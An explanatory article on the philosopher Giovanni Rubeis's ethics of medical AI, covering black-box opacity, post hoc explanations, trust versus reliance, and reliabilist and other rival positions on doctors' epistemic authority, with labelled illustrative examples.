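# Giovanni Rubeis on trust, explainability and epistemic authority in clinical AI

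## Who Rubeis is and what the dispute over opaque medical AI is about

Giovanni Rubeis is an Austrian-born philosopher and medical ethicist who writes about artificial intelligence in healthcare. He has been Professor of Health Care Ethics at the University of Graz since March 2026, according to a July 2026 interview published by the university, *What is ‘Dr AI’ supposed to decide, Giovanni Rubeis?* His book *Ethics of Medical AI* (2024) deals with AI systems that doctors, nurses and patients use in diagnosis, prognosis, choice of treatment, monitoring or care. Many of these systems are opaque, or "black boxes". A doctor can see the input and the output, but neither the doctor nor the engineers who built the system can follow how it gets from one to the other. The dispute is over what anyone should believe based on such an output.

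### Rubeis and his book

Giovanni Rubeis is a philosopher by training. He wrote his doctorate at Tübingen on Friedrich Hayek's criticism of social justice, then qualified for a professorship at Heidelberg with work on the ethics of digital healthcare. Karl Landsteiner University's *Curriculum vitae* dates his chair of biomedical and public health ethics in Krems, Austria, to 2021, and his book *Ethics of Medical AI* came out while he held it. On 1 April 2025 he became director of the institute for the ethics and history of medicine in Greifswald, Germany, as Universitätsmedizin Greifswald's *Prof. Giovanni Rubeis ist neuer Direktor des Instituts für Ethik und Geschichte* (2025) announced. Within a year he had left for Graz. Reviews of the book give affiliations that are now out of date, with Ephraim (2026), in *Review of Ethics of Medical AI*, placing him in Krems and Ma, in *Ethics of Care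 in the Era of Algorithms*, placing him in Greifswald.

His profile page from his years in Krems, Karl Landsteiner University's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Giovanni Rubeis*, lists as his particular interest the connection between questions of knowledge and ethics in medicine that relies increasingly on data. The two are linked by epistemic justice, which on that page means including groups whom big data and AI under-represent and who therefore risk being marginalized in digital healthcare. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model mostly on data from men, for example, the model will probably be worse at diagnosing women. This gap in knowledge is also unfair to women, so an ethicist who wants to address the unfairness has to examine how the knowledge was produced.

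At the University of Graz, Rubeis calls his general approach critical medical ethics. According to the department's page, *Hintergründe und Kooperationen*, this approach treats unequal power in society as a factor in who falls ill, who gets care and who can exercise autonomy. He set out its foundations in the paper *Grundzüge einer kritischen Medizinethik* ("Outlines of a critical medical ethics"). The paper argues that medical ethics repeatedly encounters problems of power and epistemic injustice but lacks the concepts to analyse them, and it borrows those concepts from the Frankfurt School and other critical theories.

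Rubeis's thesis in *Ethics of Medical AI* is that AI is changing practices, relationships and environments in healthcare, according to Karl Landsteiner University's *Pioneering Book Explores the Ethics of Medical AI*. He explained these terms in an interview on the AITEC Podcast's *#4 Giovanni Rubeis*. Practices change because doctors, who used to sort through a patient's data themselves, will increasingly work with a model that has already done much of the sorting. Relationships change because an artificial agent joins the doctor and the patient, and nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes. By environments he means both workplaces and homes, where wearable sensors and connected devices now collect health data. He is confident that these changes will happen, but he thinks they will improve healthcare only if people design the technology for that purpose.

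The book's approach comes largely from critical data studies, a field that examines who collects data, about whom and for whose benefit, and treats no dataset as neutral. On the podcast, Rubeis gave the example that people over 60 in Europe need by far the most drugs and treatment, yet drug trials under-represent them. Any model that learns from those trials will have the same gap in its data. Unequal power also affects staff. In slides for a nursing audience, Rubeis (2025) criticised the flattering picture of nurses as the guardians of humanity in a high-tech hospital, because it assumes that others develop the technology and introduce it from above, while nurses limit the harm it causes. He proposes instead that nurses help develop the systems, decide on them and introduce them.

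The book has eight chapters in two parts. The part on foundations introduces the book, defines AI, gives a short history of its medical use, and explains the basic ideas of medical and data ethics, including trust and empathy. The analytical part has one chapter each on practices, relationships and environments. The chapter on practices covers bias and the reduction of patients to numbers, and the chapter on relationships covers how doctors, nurses and patients deal with one another. The chapter on environments looks at hospitals that learn continually from their own data and at how monitoring changes a patient's home. Rubeis (2024) ends with *Instead of a Conclusion*, which draws seven lessons that he offers as a compass.

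Ephraim points out that the book works with cases, theories and models rather than an empirical study. It can therefore give reasons for wanting an explanation from a machine, but experiments would have to show whether doctors decide better once they have one. Ephraim also wanted more on which companies dominate the market and who gets priced out. If this is a gap, it is an awkward one for a book about power, but the podcast's hosts mention that the book does discuss surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

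### Why nobody can follow the model

The university's summary lists the black box among the book's key challenges for clinical and nursing practice, and connects it with the duty to inform patients. To illustrate the problem with an example that is not Rubeis's own, suppose a hospital runs a patient's chest scan through a model. The model draws a frame around a small spot in the left lung, labels it "suspected tumour" and gives it a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The radiologist had already seen the spot but was not very concerned about it.

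Early medical programs consisted of rules, and Rubeis describes on the podcast how programmers had to enter every step by hand. This model was built with machine learning instead, so nobody wrote a rule for what a tumour looks like. The engineers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed it scans for which the diagnosis is already known. Whenever the network gives a wrong score, a procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the score less wrong. After enough rounds, the network scores new scans well, and the engineers are left with the calculation and its final parameters. The network works by correlation and, as Rubeis stresses, gives no information about causes.

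Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, use Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity, which people conflate when they complain about black boxes. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, while inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

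Training opacity arises because learning is sensitive to small differences in the data, including the order in which the scans arrive. So nobody could have worked out what the finished model would be like by looking through the hospital's archive beforehand. Inference opacity would remain even if the training history were perfectly clear. The radiologist could get a printout of every parameter and still learn nothing about the spot in the left lung. Hatherley and colleagues attribute this to size, because there are more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. Size alone doesn't seem to explain it. A decision tree with several hundred branches is also too big to hold in mind, yet a doctor can follow one patient's path through it with a pencil. In a network, many parameters contribute to each score at once, and few of them stand for anything a doctor has a name for.

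The distinction matters because different information helps with each. If the hospital learns that the training scans came almost entirely from men under 50, it knows more about how the model was made and has reason to be cautious when the patient is a woman of 70. It still doesn't know why the model flagged this particular spot. Other kinds of opacity are easier to reduce. Sometimes a manufacturer hides how a system works, and sometimes the user lacks the technical education to understand it. Disclosure can help with the first and teaching with the second, but neither helps much when a network's own designers can't interpret it.

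The radiologist may have reason to be bothered by this even if the model is usually right. Hatherley and colleagues cite three problems that the philosopher Maya Krishnan identified in the debate, and the example includes all three.

- Justification: if she cannot understand how the model reached its score, she may not be justified in accepting it.
- Discrimination: she cannot tell whether the score reflects the spot or some bias in the training data.
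- Reconciliation: she thought the spot harmless and the model scored it 0.80, and without the model's grounds she has no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

The reconciliation problem causes the most trouble in daily work. Two radiologists who disagree can point at the image and argue about the edge of the spot, and one may realize they missed something. A radiologist who disagrees with the model has only its number to go on. Still, Hatherley and colleagues note that an ethical problem need not wait for a technical solution, since a record of the model's reliability can already help a clinician justify following or overruling it. One of the main disagreements among philosophers is how far such a record can justify that decision on its own.

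### What a heat map shows

The usual technical answer to inference opacity is a post hoc explanation: a separate method produces an account of the output after the model has given it. On a scan this tends to be a heat map, also called a saliency map. One common way of making it is to calculate, for each point of the image, how much the score would move if that point changed slightly. The software then colours the influential areas. If the area over the spot glows red, the radiologist learns that the spot had a large influence on the score. If the red lies over a label in the corner of the image, she should worry, because the model may have learned to recognise the hospital where the scan was taken. (Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations can miss faults of this kind.)

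She doesn't learn which feature of the spot mattered. It could have been the size, the ragged edge, the density, or some pattern that no radiologist has ever looked for. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, objects that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

Where a model works from a table of measurements, the explanation can take the form of a list of weighted features. A well-known method goes by the name of SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. It starts from the model's average prediction across patients and divides the difference between that average and the prediction for this patient among the features. Say the average score is 0.10 and this patient's is 0.80, so that there is a difference of 0.70 to account for. With invented figures, the list might read:

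| Feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Diameter of the spot | +0.35 |
| Irregular edge | +0.20 |
| Years of smoking | +0.20 |
| Patient's age | −0.05 |
| Sum | +0.70 |

This is more informative than a red patch, but it is easy to read too much into it. The figures describe the model and do not establish that smoking caused this patient's tumour, or even that there is a tumour. A clear account of how the model got to 0.80 does not rule out that 0.80 is far too high, so critics insist that explaining a prediction is not enough to justify it.

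Both kinds of explanation are local, meaning each concerns one output. Global methods try to describe how the model behaves across all patients, for instance by plotting how its predictions change as the diameter of the spot increases. All these explanations, local and global, are approximations. Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation completely faithful to the model would be equal to the model, and then nobody would need the model. Her argument establishes that a usable explanation leaves something out, but not whether what remains is good enough for the radiologist's purpose. Hatherley and colleagues disagree with the critics on that point.

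### Trust, reliance and authority

The radiologist relies on the scanner to measure the spot correctly. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will get things right, which doesn't require believing that it means well. If the scanner is miscalibrated, she will be annoyed and may complain to the manufacturer, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it.

The patient's attitude to the radiologist is different. He expects her to be competent, and he also expects her to examine his scan carefully because his health matters to her. If she rushed through it to get home early, she would have wronged him even if the spot was harmless and her report was correct. On many philosophical accounts, trust is reliance plus the expectation that the other party is committed to one's interests, which makes betrayal possible.

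On such an account, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust a model, since it has no commitments to break. Apparent trust in a model may be reliance on it, together with trust in the people who built it, bought it and are supposed to check it. Doctors and researchers who speak of trusting an output mostly mean something close to reliance, and this looser usage does little harm as long as one remembers that a system can deserve reliance without being capable of loyalty. It is more serious to confuse the trust people have with the trust that is warranted. A pleasant interface may be enough to make people trust a system, in either sense, but their trust is warranted only if there are good reasons to think that the system, or the person, deserves it.

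Patients usually cannot judge a scan for themselves, so they depend on what philosophers call an epistemic authority, a person or source whose judgement others have good reason to accept in place of their own. When a radiologist says a spot is harmless, a sensible patient drops his own hunch rather than averaging it with her opinion. He cannot check her reasoning, but he has grounds to defer to her because she has years of training and a licence she can lose, and colleagues look over her work. He can also ask her to explain her judgement. Her authority covers what the spot probably is, but not whether he should spend what may be his last years having surgery.

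A model that reads scans well is a second candidate for this position, and it may be better than the radiologist at finding tumours. If she accepts its reading whenever it differs from hers, she is only passing on its results, and the patient is deferring to a system that neither of them can question. But if she never accepts its reading over her own, the hospital has wasted its money on the model. She therefore needs a way to tell when its reading should override hers.

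Rubeis has met a small version of this problem as an expert himself. The German edition of his book, *Ethik der KI in der Medizin*, began as a machine translation, and he told the University of Graz that some passages were excellent while glaring errors followed two sentences later. He ended up checking and revising the entire text. He does not compare this with diagnosis, but the radiologist is in a harder position. Rubeis could check every sentence against the English original, which he had written himself. The radiologist may not find out whether the spot is a tumour until after a biopsy or a year of waiting, and she has to decide before then whether to put the patient through either. When does she have good reason to trust the model's output, and when does the patient, who must rely on both her judgement and the model?

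## What Rubeis says about opacity, explanation and the doctor's authority

Rubeis gives no general answer to whether the radiologist should trust the model. When the University of Graz asked him whether AI was beneficial or dangerous for medicine, he said it could be both, depending on who designed a system, why and how they designed it, and what data they trained it on. He had made a similar argument in a German journal article two years earlier. According to Karl Landsteiner University's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2024), he argued there that nobody can predict whether AI will make medicine better or worse, but that people can steer its development.

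He doesn't present his conditions for trust as a formal argument, but his statements fit together roughly like this:

1. How well a medical AI performs depends heavily on human choices about its design, data and purpose.
2. Its results are often incomprehensible.
3. Health professionals are responsible for making sure that patients understand their treatment.
4. Treatment needs a trusting relationship between people, and AI cannot supply the empathy.
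5. Therefore doctors may delegate some tasks to AI, but humans must keep the final responsibility and the personal contact with patients.

Rubeis makes the points about design, understanding, empathy and responsibility in his own words, in interviews. The points about incomprehensible results and delegation come from his university's summary of *Ethics of Medical AI*. The descriptions of the book's warnings about reducing patients to data and of its closing lessons come from reviewers. The points attributed to his slides and papers come directly from those documents.

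In this argument, Rubeis does not say how accurate a system has to be before a doctor may rely on it, which is where many philosophers would start. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Others ask for calibrated trust, which matches how often a system is right in the kind of case at hand. Rubeis uses neither term in the Graz interview, the slides or the papers discussed below, though his book cites Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's 2018 defence of reliabilism about computer models.

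### What the patient has to understand

Rubeis sets a high standard for the duty to inform patients before they consent. He told the University of Graz that professionals must ensure every patient always understands "the significance, risks and alternatives of a treatment". Karl Landsteiner University connects this duty with the black box.

An opaque model threatens only part of this. Suppose the radiologist's patient has to decide on a biopsy. She can tell him how the needle goes in, that it may cause a collapsed lung, and that he could instead wait three months and have another scan, all without knowing how the model got to 0.80. The model's opacity matters when she explains the significance of the biopsy, because whether he needs one depends on how likely the tumour is. If the hospital's records show that eight in ten patients with such a score had a tumour, she can tell him so, which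 is useful. But if he asks why she thinks he is one of the eight, she can't answer from the model.

So opacity undermines consent at one particular point, and how much depends on what is at stake. A patient may accept an unexplained number as a reason for a second scan but not as a reason to have part of a lung removed. Rubeis doesn't draw this distinction in the interview. According to the university's summary, the book discusses strategies for the problem, but the summary doesn't name them.

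### What an explanation could add

In Karl Landsteiner University's *Giovanni Rubeis, Medical Ethicist and Philosopher*, Rubeis says AI systems can never replace a human, partly because they can't identify causes. This also limits what a post hoc explanation can show, although he doesn't apply the point to heat maps or SHAP values there. For example, if doctors give a certain drug to the sickest patients, a model may learn from hospital records that patients on the drug die more often. A perfectly faithful explanation would then list the drug among the factors that raised a patient's risk score, and a doctor who mistook those factors for causes might stop the drug.

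The argument favours humans less than it seems to, though. Medical researchers establish that a drug works largely by statistics, and they can infer a cause because patients are randomly assigned. Much of the limit therefore lies in the records a model learns from. The argument also matters more for choosing treatments than for reading scans, where a good correlation may be enough to tell the radiologist whether a spot is a tumour.

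The information Rubeis asks for (who built the system, for what purpose, and on what data) is mostly about training. In Søgaard's terms, which Rubeis doesn't use here, it reduces training opacity but not inference opacity. Rubeis also told the University of Graz that diverse data and technical checks can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it.

His experience with the machine translation of his book comes closer to calibrated trust. Some errors arose because the system translated technical terms such as "informed consent" into German. An editor who knows this has an idea of where to be suspicious, even without understanding how the system works.

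His slides for nurses, *Einsatz von KI* (Rubeis, 2025), open with another example, a quotation about an unnamed diagnostic tool that the next slide identifies as the stethoscope. Writing in 1821, the doctor John Forbes considered it one of medicine's great discoveries but doubted that it would ever come into general use, because it took time, troubled doctor and patient alike and went against all the profession's habits. The example is a warning against mistaking unfamiliarity for a defect. It could also support the reliabilists, since René Laennec, who invented the stethoscope, compared the sounds he heard in patients with what he later found at autopsy. A hospital can compare a model's scores with biopsies in much the same way.

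### Delegation and personal contact

Rubeis's slides also contain his clearest statement of which division of labour he wants. He sketches several possible roles for AI, nurses and patients, then sorts some of them into a desirable and an undesirable combination:

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Enabler: supports decisions and takes over time-consuming tasks | Substitute: replaces doctors |
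| Nurse | Enhanced practitioner: uses AI as support and concentrates on patients | Supervisor: watches automated processes and talks to patients when necessary |
| Patient | Empowered patient: gains autonomy and confidence | Emancipated customer: leaves the role of patient behind |

He expects the undesirable combination to make processes smoother by sacrificing the relationship between nurse and patient. He also describes a nurse who loses autonomy by acting as a mediator, passing messages between the AI and the patient. The radiologist who accepts every score is in much the same position, because she still talks to the patient but has no judgement of her own to contribute.

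Rubeis told the University of Graz that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good first point of contact for many people with health problems. They draw on vast amounts of data, have unlimited time and always stay friendly, and he admits that doctors can't match this. But he denies that AI can fulfil the promise of an empathetic relationship, so he considers trust between people vital to medicine and wants both sides to cultivate it.

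This claim could mean two things. If he means that patients recover less well without human contact, researchers could test that, but he cites no such test in the interview. If he means that empathy requires someone who cares, a chatbot can't provide it, however well its users do. But then a patient who got good advice from a chatbot at three in the morning may wonder what he has missed. Responsibility seems a better basis for the argument, because someone has to answer for it if a patient misunderstood the risks of surgery, and a chatbot can't.

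A hospital could keep a human in the room and still leave all the scans to the model, so that its doctors can spend the time with patients. The American cardiologist Eric Topol hopes for something like this and calls the result "deep empathy". Rubeis is wary of the idea, partly because the hospital could use the time saved to employ fewer doctors. He warned in Graz of a two-tier system in which people who can afford it see a human and everyone else gets the AI.

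His principle that final responsibility must stay with humans also leaves unclear which humans are responsible. He infers the principle from the fact that an AI's quality depends on what humans have done. But the people who chose the training data work for the manufacturer, and others at the hospital bought the system. The radiologist may have had no say in either decision. In a portrait of him, Karl Landsteiner University quotes him as saying that AI systems are to some extent "non-human actors" and that the question of liability for delegated tasks remains open. Until that question is settled, responsibility may in practice fall on whoever signed the report.

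### From patient to customer

Rubeis thinks the doctor's authority is shrinking for reasons that go beyond AI. He says in the same portrait that people are less willing to leave decisions about their health to doctors alone, so professionals must balance their duty of care against what the patient wants. In *“Democratizing” artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022) examined the popular view that AI will complete this change by giving patients their own data and the means to interpret it. They searched for publications that mentioned AI and democracy together, found 2,071 articles, and analysed 35 texts that covered the subject in detail.

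Writers used the word "democratizing" in four main ways. Some meant that AI would make medicine itself more democratic. Others wanted to let health professionals without programming skills build and use AI. A third group wanted to open up data and make it more representative, and a fourth wanted to put AI under public control, through participation or law.

Of the hopes for AI in medicine, the hope that it will democratize medicine bears most on the doctor's authority. Topol, its best-known advocate, argues that patients should own their health data, and his first reasons are "It is your body" and "You paid for it." Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler read him as making the patient a consumer who meets the doctor on equal terms. Citing Jessica Morley and Luciano Floridi, they object that no clear evidence shows that health apps and similar mobile technology strengthen patients' autonomy. They also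 suspect that talk of empowerment often serves to cut costs and shift responsibility from society to the individual.

Their other objection concerns what they call the big data divide, between people who provide data and those with the means to process it. A man who owns his lung scan still can't read it. If he no longer accepts the radiologist's reading, he will probably need some company's model, which he is even less able to question. He has then replaced one epistemic authority with another that, unlike the radiologist, has no medical licence that can be revoked.

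Rubeis lists the empowered patient among the roles he wants, so his argument is not a defence of paternalism. But that patient is hard to distinguish from the emancipated customer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about his scan and brings a list of questions to the radiologist seems empowered. If he gets the same answers from ChatGPT and cancels the appointment, he seems more like the customer.

To remedy this, Rubeis and his colleagues call for rights that ensure fair distribution, and for democratic control of the infrastructure behind medical AI, with a say for everyone affected by its use. This could give patients reason to trust the purposes of the people who run a system. But it wouldn't show that the score of 0.80 is right, because an honest public body can still buy a bad model. It's also possible for a company that nobody should trust with power to build an accurate model.

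### When data outrank the patient's account

Patients can also lose authority to their own data. In November 2024 Rubeis spoke on the podcast of the Austrian Society of General Practice about "digital positivism" as a risk of data-intensive medicine. Karl Landsteiner University lists the talk by title but does not define the term. Positivism is roughly the view that only observation and measurement give real knowledge, so digital positivism would then mean treating data as a neutral and complete picture of the patient. This reading fits Rubeis's other work. In the slides he describes a patient role called the "data double", in which a data model represents the patient. Ephraim reports that Rubeis warns in the book against reducing patients to quantifiable data, and against relying so heavily on technology and empirical knowledge that the patient's personality counts for less.

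Mental healthcare is a good example of how this could happen, because so much depends on what patients say about themselves. In *iHealth* (2022), Rubeis reviewed studies of three techniques used in this field: self-monitoring, data mining and ecological momentary assessment, which prompts people to report their mood or behaviour during daily life. He thought that together they might help prevent mental illness, predict its onset, tailor treatment and involve patients in it. He also saw problems for autonomy, privacy and data security, and a potential for bias.

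In an invented case, a woman with depression tells her psychiatrist that she has had a terrible month. Her phone shows regular sleep, more walking than before, and an average mood of six out of ten. If the psychiatrist treats the data as neutral, he will conclude that she is improving and misremembering the month. But he could be wrong even if every reading is accurate, because she may have walked more because she couldn't bear to be at home, and tapped "six" to dismiss the prompt.

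This doesn't mean the psychiatrist should always accept her account. People misremember their moods, which is one reason researchers ask about them in the moment. The psychiatrist should ask her about the discrepancy, and even an imperfect explanation could help with that. If an opaque model condenses all the readings into a single relapse score, neither of them knows what to discuss. A list of the readings that lowered the score would at least give her something to dispute. Rubeis doesn't propose this use of explanations in these texts, but it would suit his concern about whose knowledge counts.

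### Ethics during development

If much depends on who designs a system and why, ethicists have reason to get involved before it reaches a patient. *Integrating ethics in digital mental healthcare technologies* (Spahl and Rubeis, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with Lina, a smartphone game that uses augmented reality to strengthen adolescents' sense of belonging. School classes play it together over six weekly sessions. The ethicists collected principles from the literature, reviewed 38 articles on comparable games, interviewed Lina's developers, held workshops with them and read project documents. From this they compiled an "ethics roadmap", an interactive website for developers of later versions.

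The method changes principles as well as applying them. "Accessibility" became, among other things, an instruction to place the game's markers within reach of players in wheelchairs. Lina also tells players whom to look for next. This gets children to interact, so although one could criticise it as restricting their autonomy, the ethicists added "social connection" to the roadmap. They had found that principle in only one text in their survey of the ethics literature.

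Spahl and Rubeis agreed with the developers to use the roadmap as a tool for reflection, not a checklist. That is sensible for a game still under development, but it makes the roadmap poor evidence for an outsider, because a hospital can hardly check a manufacturer's reflection as it would check compliance with a requirement. Spahl and Rubeis also acknowledge that some colleagues showed little interest, and that one developer declined an interview because somebody else was handling the application to the ethics committee.

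This is in some tension with Rubeis's statement in Graz that developers must consider ethics from the start. The ethicists were part of the Lina project from its beginning, but the game built on an earlier prototype, and its core design was already in place. They treat this as common in applied research, and they are probably right, which suggests that his demand is often unrealistic. Lina is also not an opaque diagnostic model, and the paper doesn't address how a doctor should judge an output she can't explain.

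### Ephraim's objection

According to Ma, the seven lessons that close the book emphasise transparency, accountability and the social determinants of health. Transparency lets users judge a system and accountability gives its makers a reason to get it right, so both bear directly on trust. Ephraim wanted more on the companies behind the products, and asks where health professionals in developing countries should begin when their hospitals lack staff, training and equipment.

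Rubeis's other work contains a good reply to the objection about the companies. The 2022 paper on democratization describes the power of a few large technology firms as a possible threat to democracy, and the bibliography of the book's closing chapter includes his 2023 article on medicine in the age of surveillance capitalism. The objection may hold against the book's treatment of the market, but it doesn't show that he has overlooked the problem.

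His reasoning about costs is weaker. He told the University of Graz that building ethics into development may cost more at first but saves on compensation for damage later. In the same answer he worried that a health system could get away with an AI's misdiagnoses because it would remain financially viable. Such a system would have little compensation to save on. His economic argument for ethics therefore holds only where courts or regulators make somebody pay for the errors, which may be least likely for patients in poorly funded systems.

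The objection about underfunded hospitals is stronger. Rubeis's conditions depend on a professional having time to explain the treatment and maintain a relationship with the patient. Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler do discuss the hope that AI will widen access to care in poorer countries, and give the example of a tool that analyses children's faces for signs of genetic syndromes, so that doctors in areas without specialists know whom to refer. Karl Landsteiner University also lists him as a co-author of a 2025 study of heart disease apps in India. His warning about two-tier care explains why it would be unjust to leave the poor with only a machine. But in a clinic with no radiologist, the scan may go unread without the model, and the nurse there can't use his conditions to decide whether to act on a score of 0.80.

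## Philosophical arguments over trusting a reliable system that nobody can explain

A nurse in a clinic without a radiologist could ignore how the model works and ask how often its scores are right. Reliabilists think this is the correct question. Durán and Formanek, whose 2018 paper Rubeis cites, built a theory on it for computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI gets the dose right most of the time, hospital staff may believe that its next dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

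The comparisons between Rubeis's position and these arguments are not his own. They rest on what he says in his interviews, slides and papers.

### Where the evidence of reliability comes from

Staff need some reason to think that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from the 2018 paper:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation).
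- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects core features of the model or only an artefact, such as a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate the system and approve or reject it.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

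In their view, explanations only move the problem to the program that produces them. Suppose engineers write a second program to explain dose-AI, and it produces a neat decision tree. The second program is opaque too, so the doctor has no reason yet to believe that the tree represents what dose-AI does, and she would need a third program to explain the second.

They are inconsistent about whether transparency is needed. In their abstract, they promise a theory that does not require it, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If it were necessary, nobody could establish that dose-AI is reliable. Their argument works better if information about how a model works is one more indicator of reliability, useful when available but not required.

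### One test in two clinics

A system's record of reliability holds only for the kind of patients it was tested on. A hypothetical test flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
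| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Positive results that are correct | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |

The test classifies 90% of patients correctly in both clinics. But a doctor who concludes that 90% of the patients who test positive are ill greatly overestimates the proportion in both clinics, especially the one with less disease. She can be much more confident in negative results, since about 99% of them are correct even in the clinic with more disease.

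A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, while odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11.

Calibrated trust has to vary with these differences. In the clinic with more disease, it means treating a positive result as equally likely to be right or wrong, and a negative one as nearly conclusive. The meaning of the lung model's score also depends on how common tumours are. Suppose that 10% of the patients a hospital scans have tumours, and that eight in ten patients with a score of 0.80 have one. If the hospital then uses the model to screen people of whom only 1% have tumours, a person with the same score has about a 27% chance of having one, assuming that tumours and harmless spots look alike in both groups.

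A heat map would not reveal this, because the model works the same way on both groups. The nurse needs to know which patients the model was tested on and how common tumours are among her own patients. Rubeis asks about training data, but a hospital also needs results from patients like its own.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism ascribes reliability to the computer alone, although beliefs also depend on the person who reads the output. They give the example of a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Similarly, in the example of the two clinics, a doctor who knows how common the disease is can form accurate beliefs from the same positive results that mislead her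 colleague.

Schmidt and Blatt also complain that the theory leaves open how often a process must yield true beliefs to count as reliable. The minimum is more often than not, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes.

### From believing a result to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a reliable result does not settle what doctors should do. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the algorithm's result and say they are putting safety first.

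Suppose, for illustration, that early treatment works and that leaving an infection untreated is nine times as bad as giving a baby needless antibiotics. Treating is then better whenever the probability of infection exceeds 10%. A positive result from the test above would justify antibiotics on a ward where it means a 50% chance of infection, but not on one where it means an 8% chance. Someone who thinks an untreated infection is 20 times as bad would treat on both wards, and the test's accuracy cannot settle which weighting is right.

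Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to deliberate about the result. They argue that patients lose autonomy when a system offers only one treatment, and that this is a separate problem from opacity. They suggest that the system rank several suitable treatments. Doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners that they can't fully explain.

Rubeis agrees that final responsibility must stay with humans, but he starts with who built the system and for what purpose, whereas Durán and Jongsma start with whether the result is true. Neither approach gives the nurse a numerical threshold for acting on the result, although reliabilists such as Durán and Jongsma at least tell her what evidence to look for.

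### Relying on a model without trusting it

Durán and Jongsma speak of trusting a model's results. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, thinks we can only rely on them, as a burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave home at nine every Monday without trusting her to. Philosophers differ over what trust adds to reliance. Russell Hardin holds that someone I trust must take my interests into account because they are mine, while Annette Baier holds that they must have goodwill toward me. Others hold that trusting people means judging that they ought to do something, so that they deserve blame if they don't try. A model has no motives, and nobody would sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis, so Hatherley concludes that it can't be trusted on any of these accounts. He would rename the European Union's "trustworthy AI" project "reliable AI".

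Hatherley also expects models to displace doctors' epistemic authority. He argues that if a model becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, they will be obliged to defer to it. Patients will then depend on something that can't care about them. A stethoscope doesn't displace a doctor's authority, because she still judges what she hears.

A model's better performance doesn't by itself mean that a radiologist should defer to it. The model can beat radiologists on average and still do worse than one who knows something about her patient that isn't in the scan. Even when she should defer, her patient can trust her to know when to do so, much as he trusts her to choose a competent laboratory. Hatherley also sets aside what he calls social trust, which people place in hospitals or in medicine as a whole. If models take over more of the work, much of patients' trust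 may shift to these institutions.

Some philosophers prefer to widen the concept of trust. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, discuss several attempts, including Mariarosaria Taddeo's "e-trust", which rests on how often an agent has succeeded at similar tasks. They reply that success rates explain only why a system is reliable. *Beyond the algorithm*, a 2026 review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, includes a more modest proposal by Ramón Alvarado. He thinks AI could at most deserve "epistemic trust", which people give to something purely as a source of information, and he leaves open whether it does. Epistemic trust is close to what Hatherley calls reliance, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about terminology.

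Like Hatherley, Rubeis concludes that patients need a human being they can trust, but he argues from empathy. He is also less fatalistic about authority. Hatherley asks what will follow if AI outperforms doctors, whereas Rubeis thinks people can still decide whether AI becomes an enabler or a substitute.

### What doctors owe their patients

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that doctors should usually not act on a model's results if they can't explain them, even if the model is reliable. Chan's "Core Claim" is that doctors can treat patients effectively, and respect their dignity and autonomy, only if they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Some patients deny bad news because they lack information, and an explanation can remove their doubts. Patients also have to choose between treatments according to their own priorities, and they are more likely to endure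 the side effects of chemotherapy if they know why the doctor recommended it.

Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker, if she can confirm its suggestion herself once she has seen it. She may also use one for patients in desperate situations, who have little to lose, under conditions similar to those for experimental therapies.

If the radiologist looks at the spot again and now notices its ragged edge, she has used the model as a co-pilot. If she still thinks the spot is harmless, Chan would have her consult a colleague and then follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide. But following her own judgement means disregarding the model where it could help most, when it detects something no radiologist can see. If the model has usually been right in such disagreements, some patients will miss a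 biopsy they needed.

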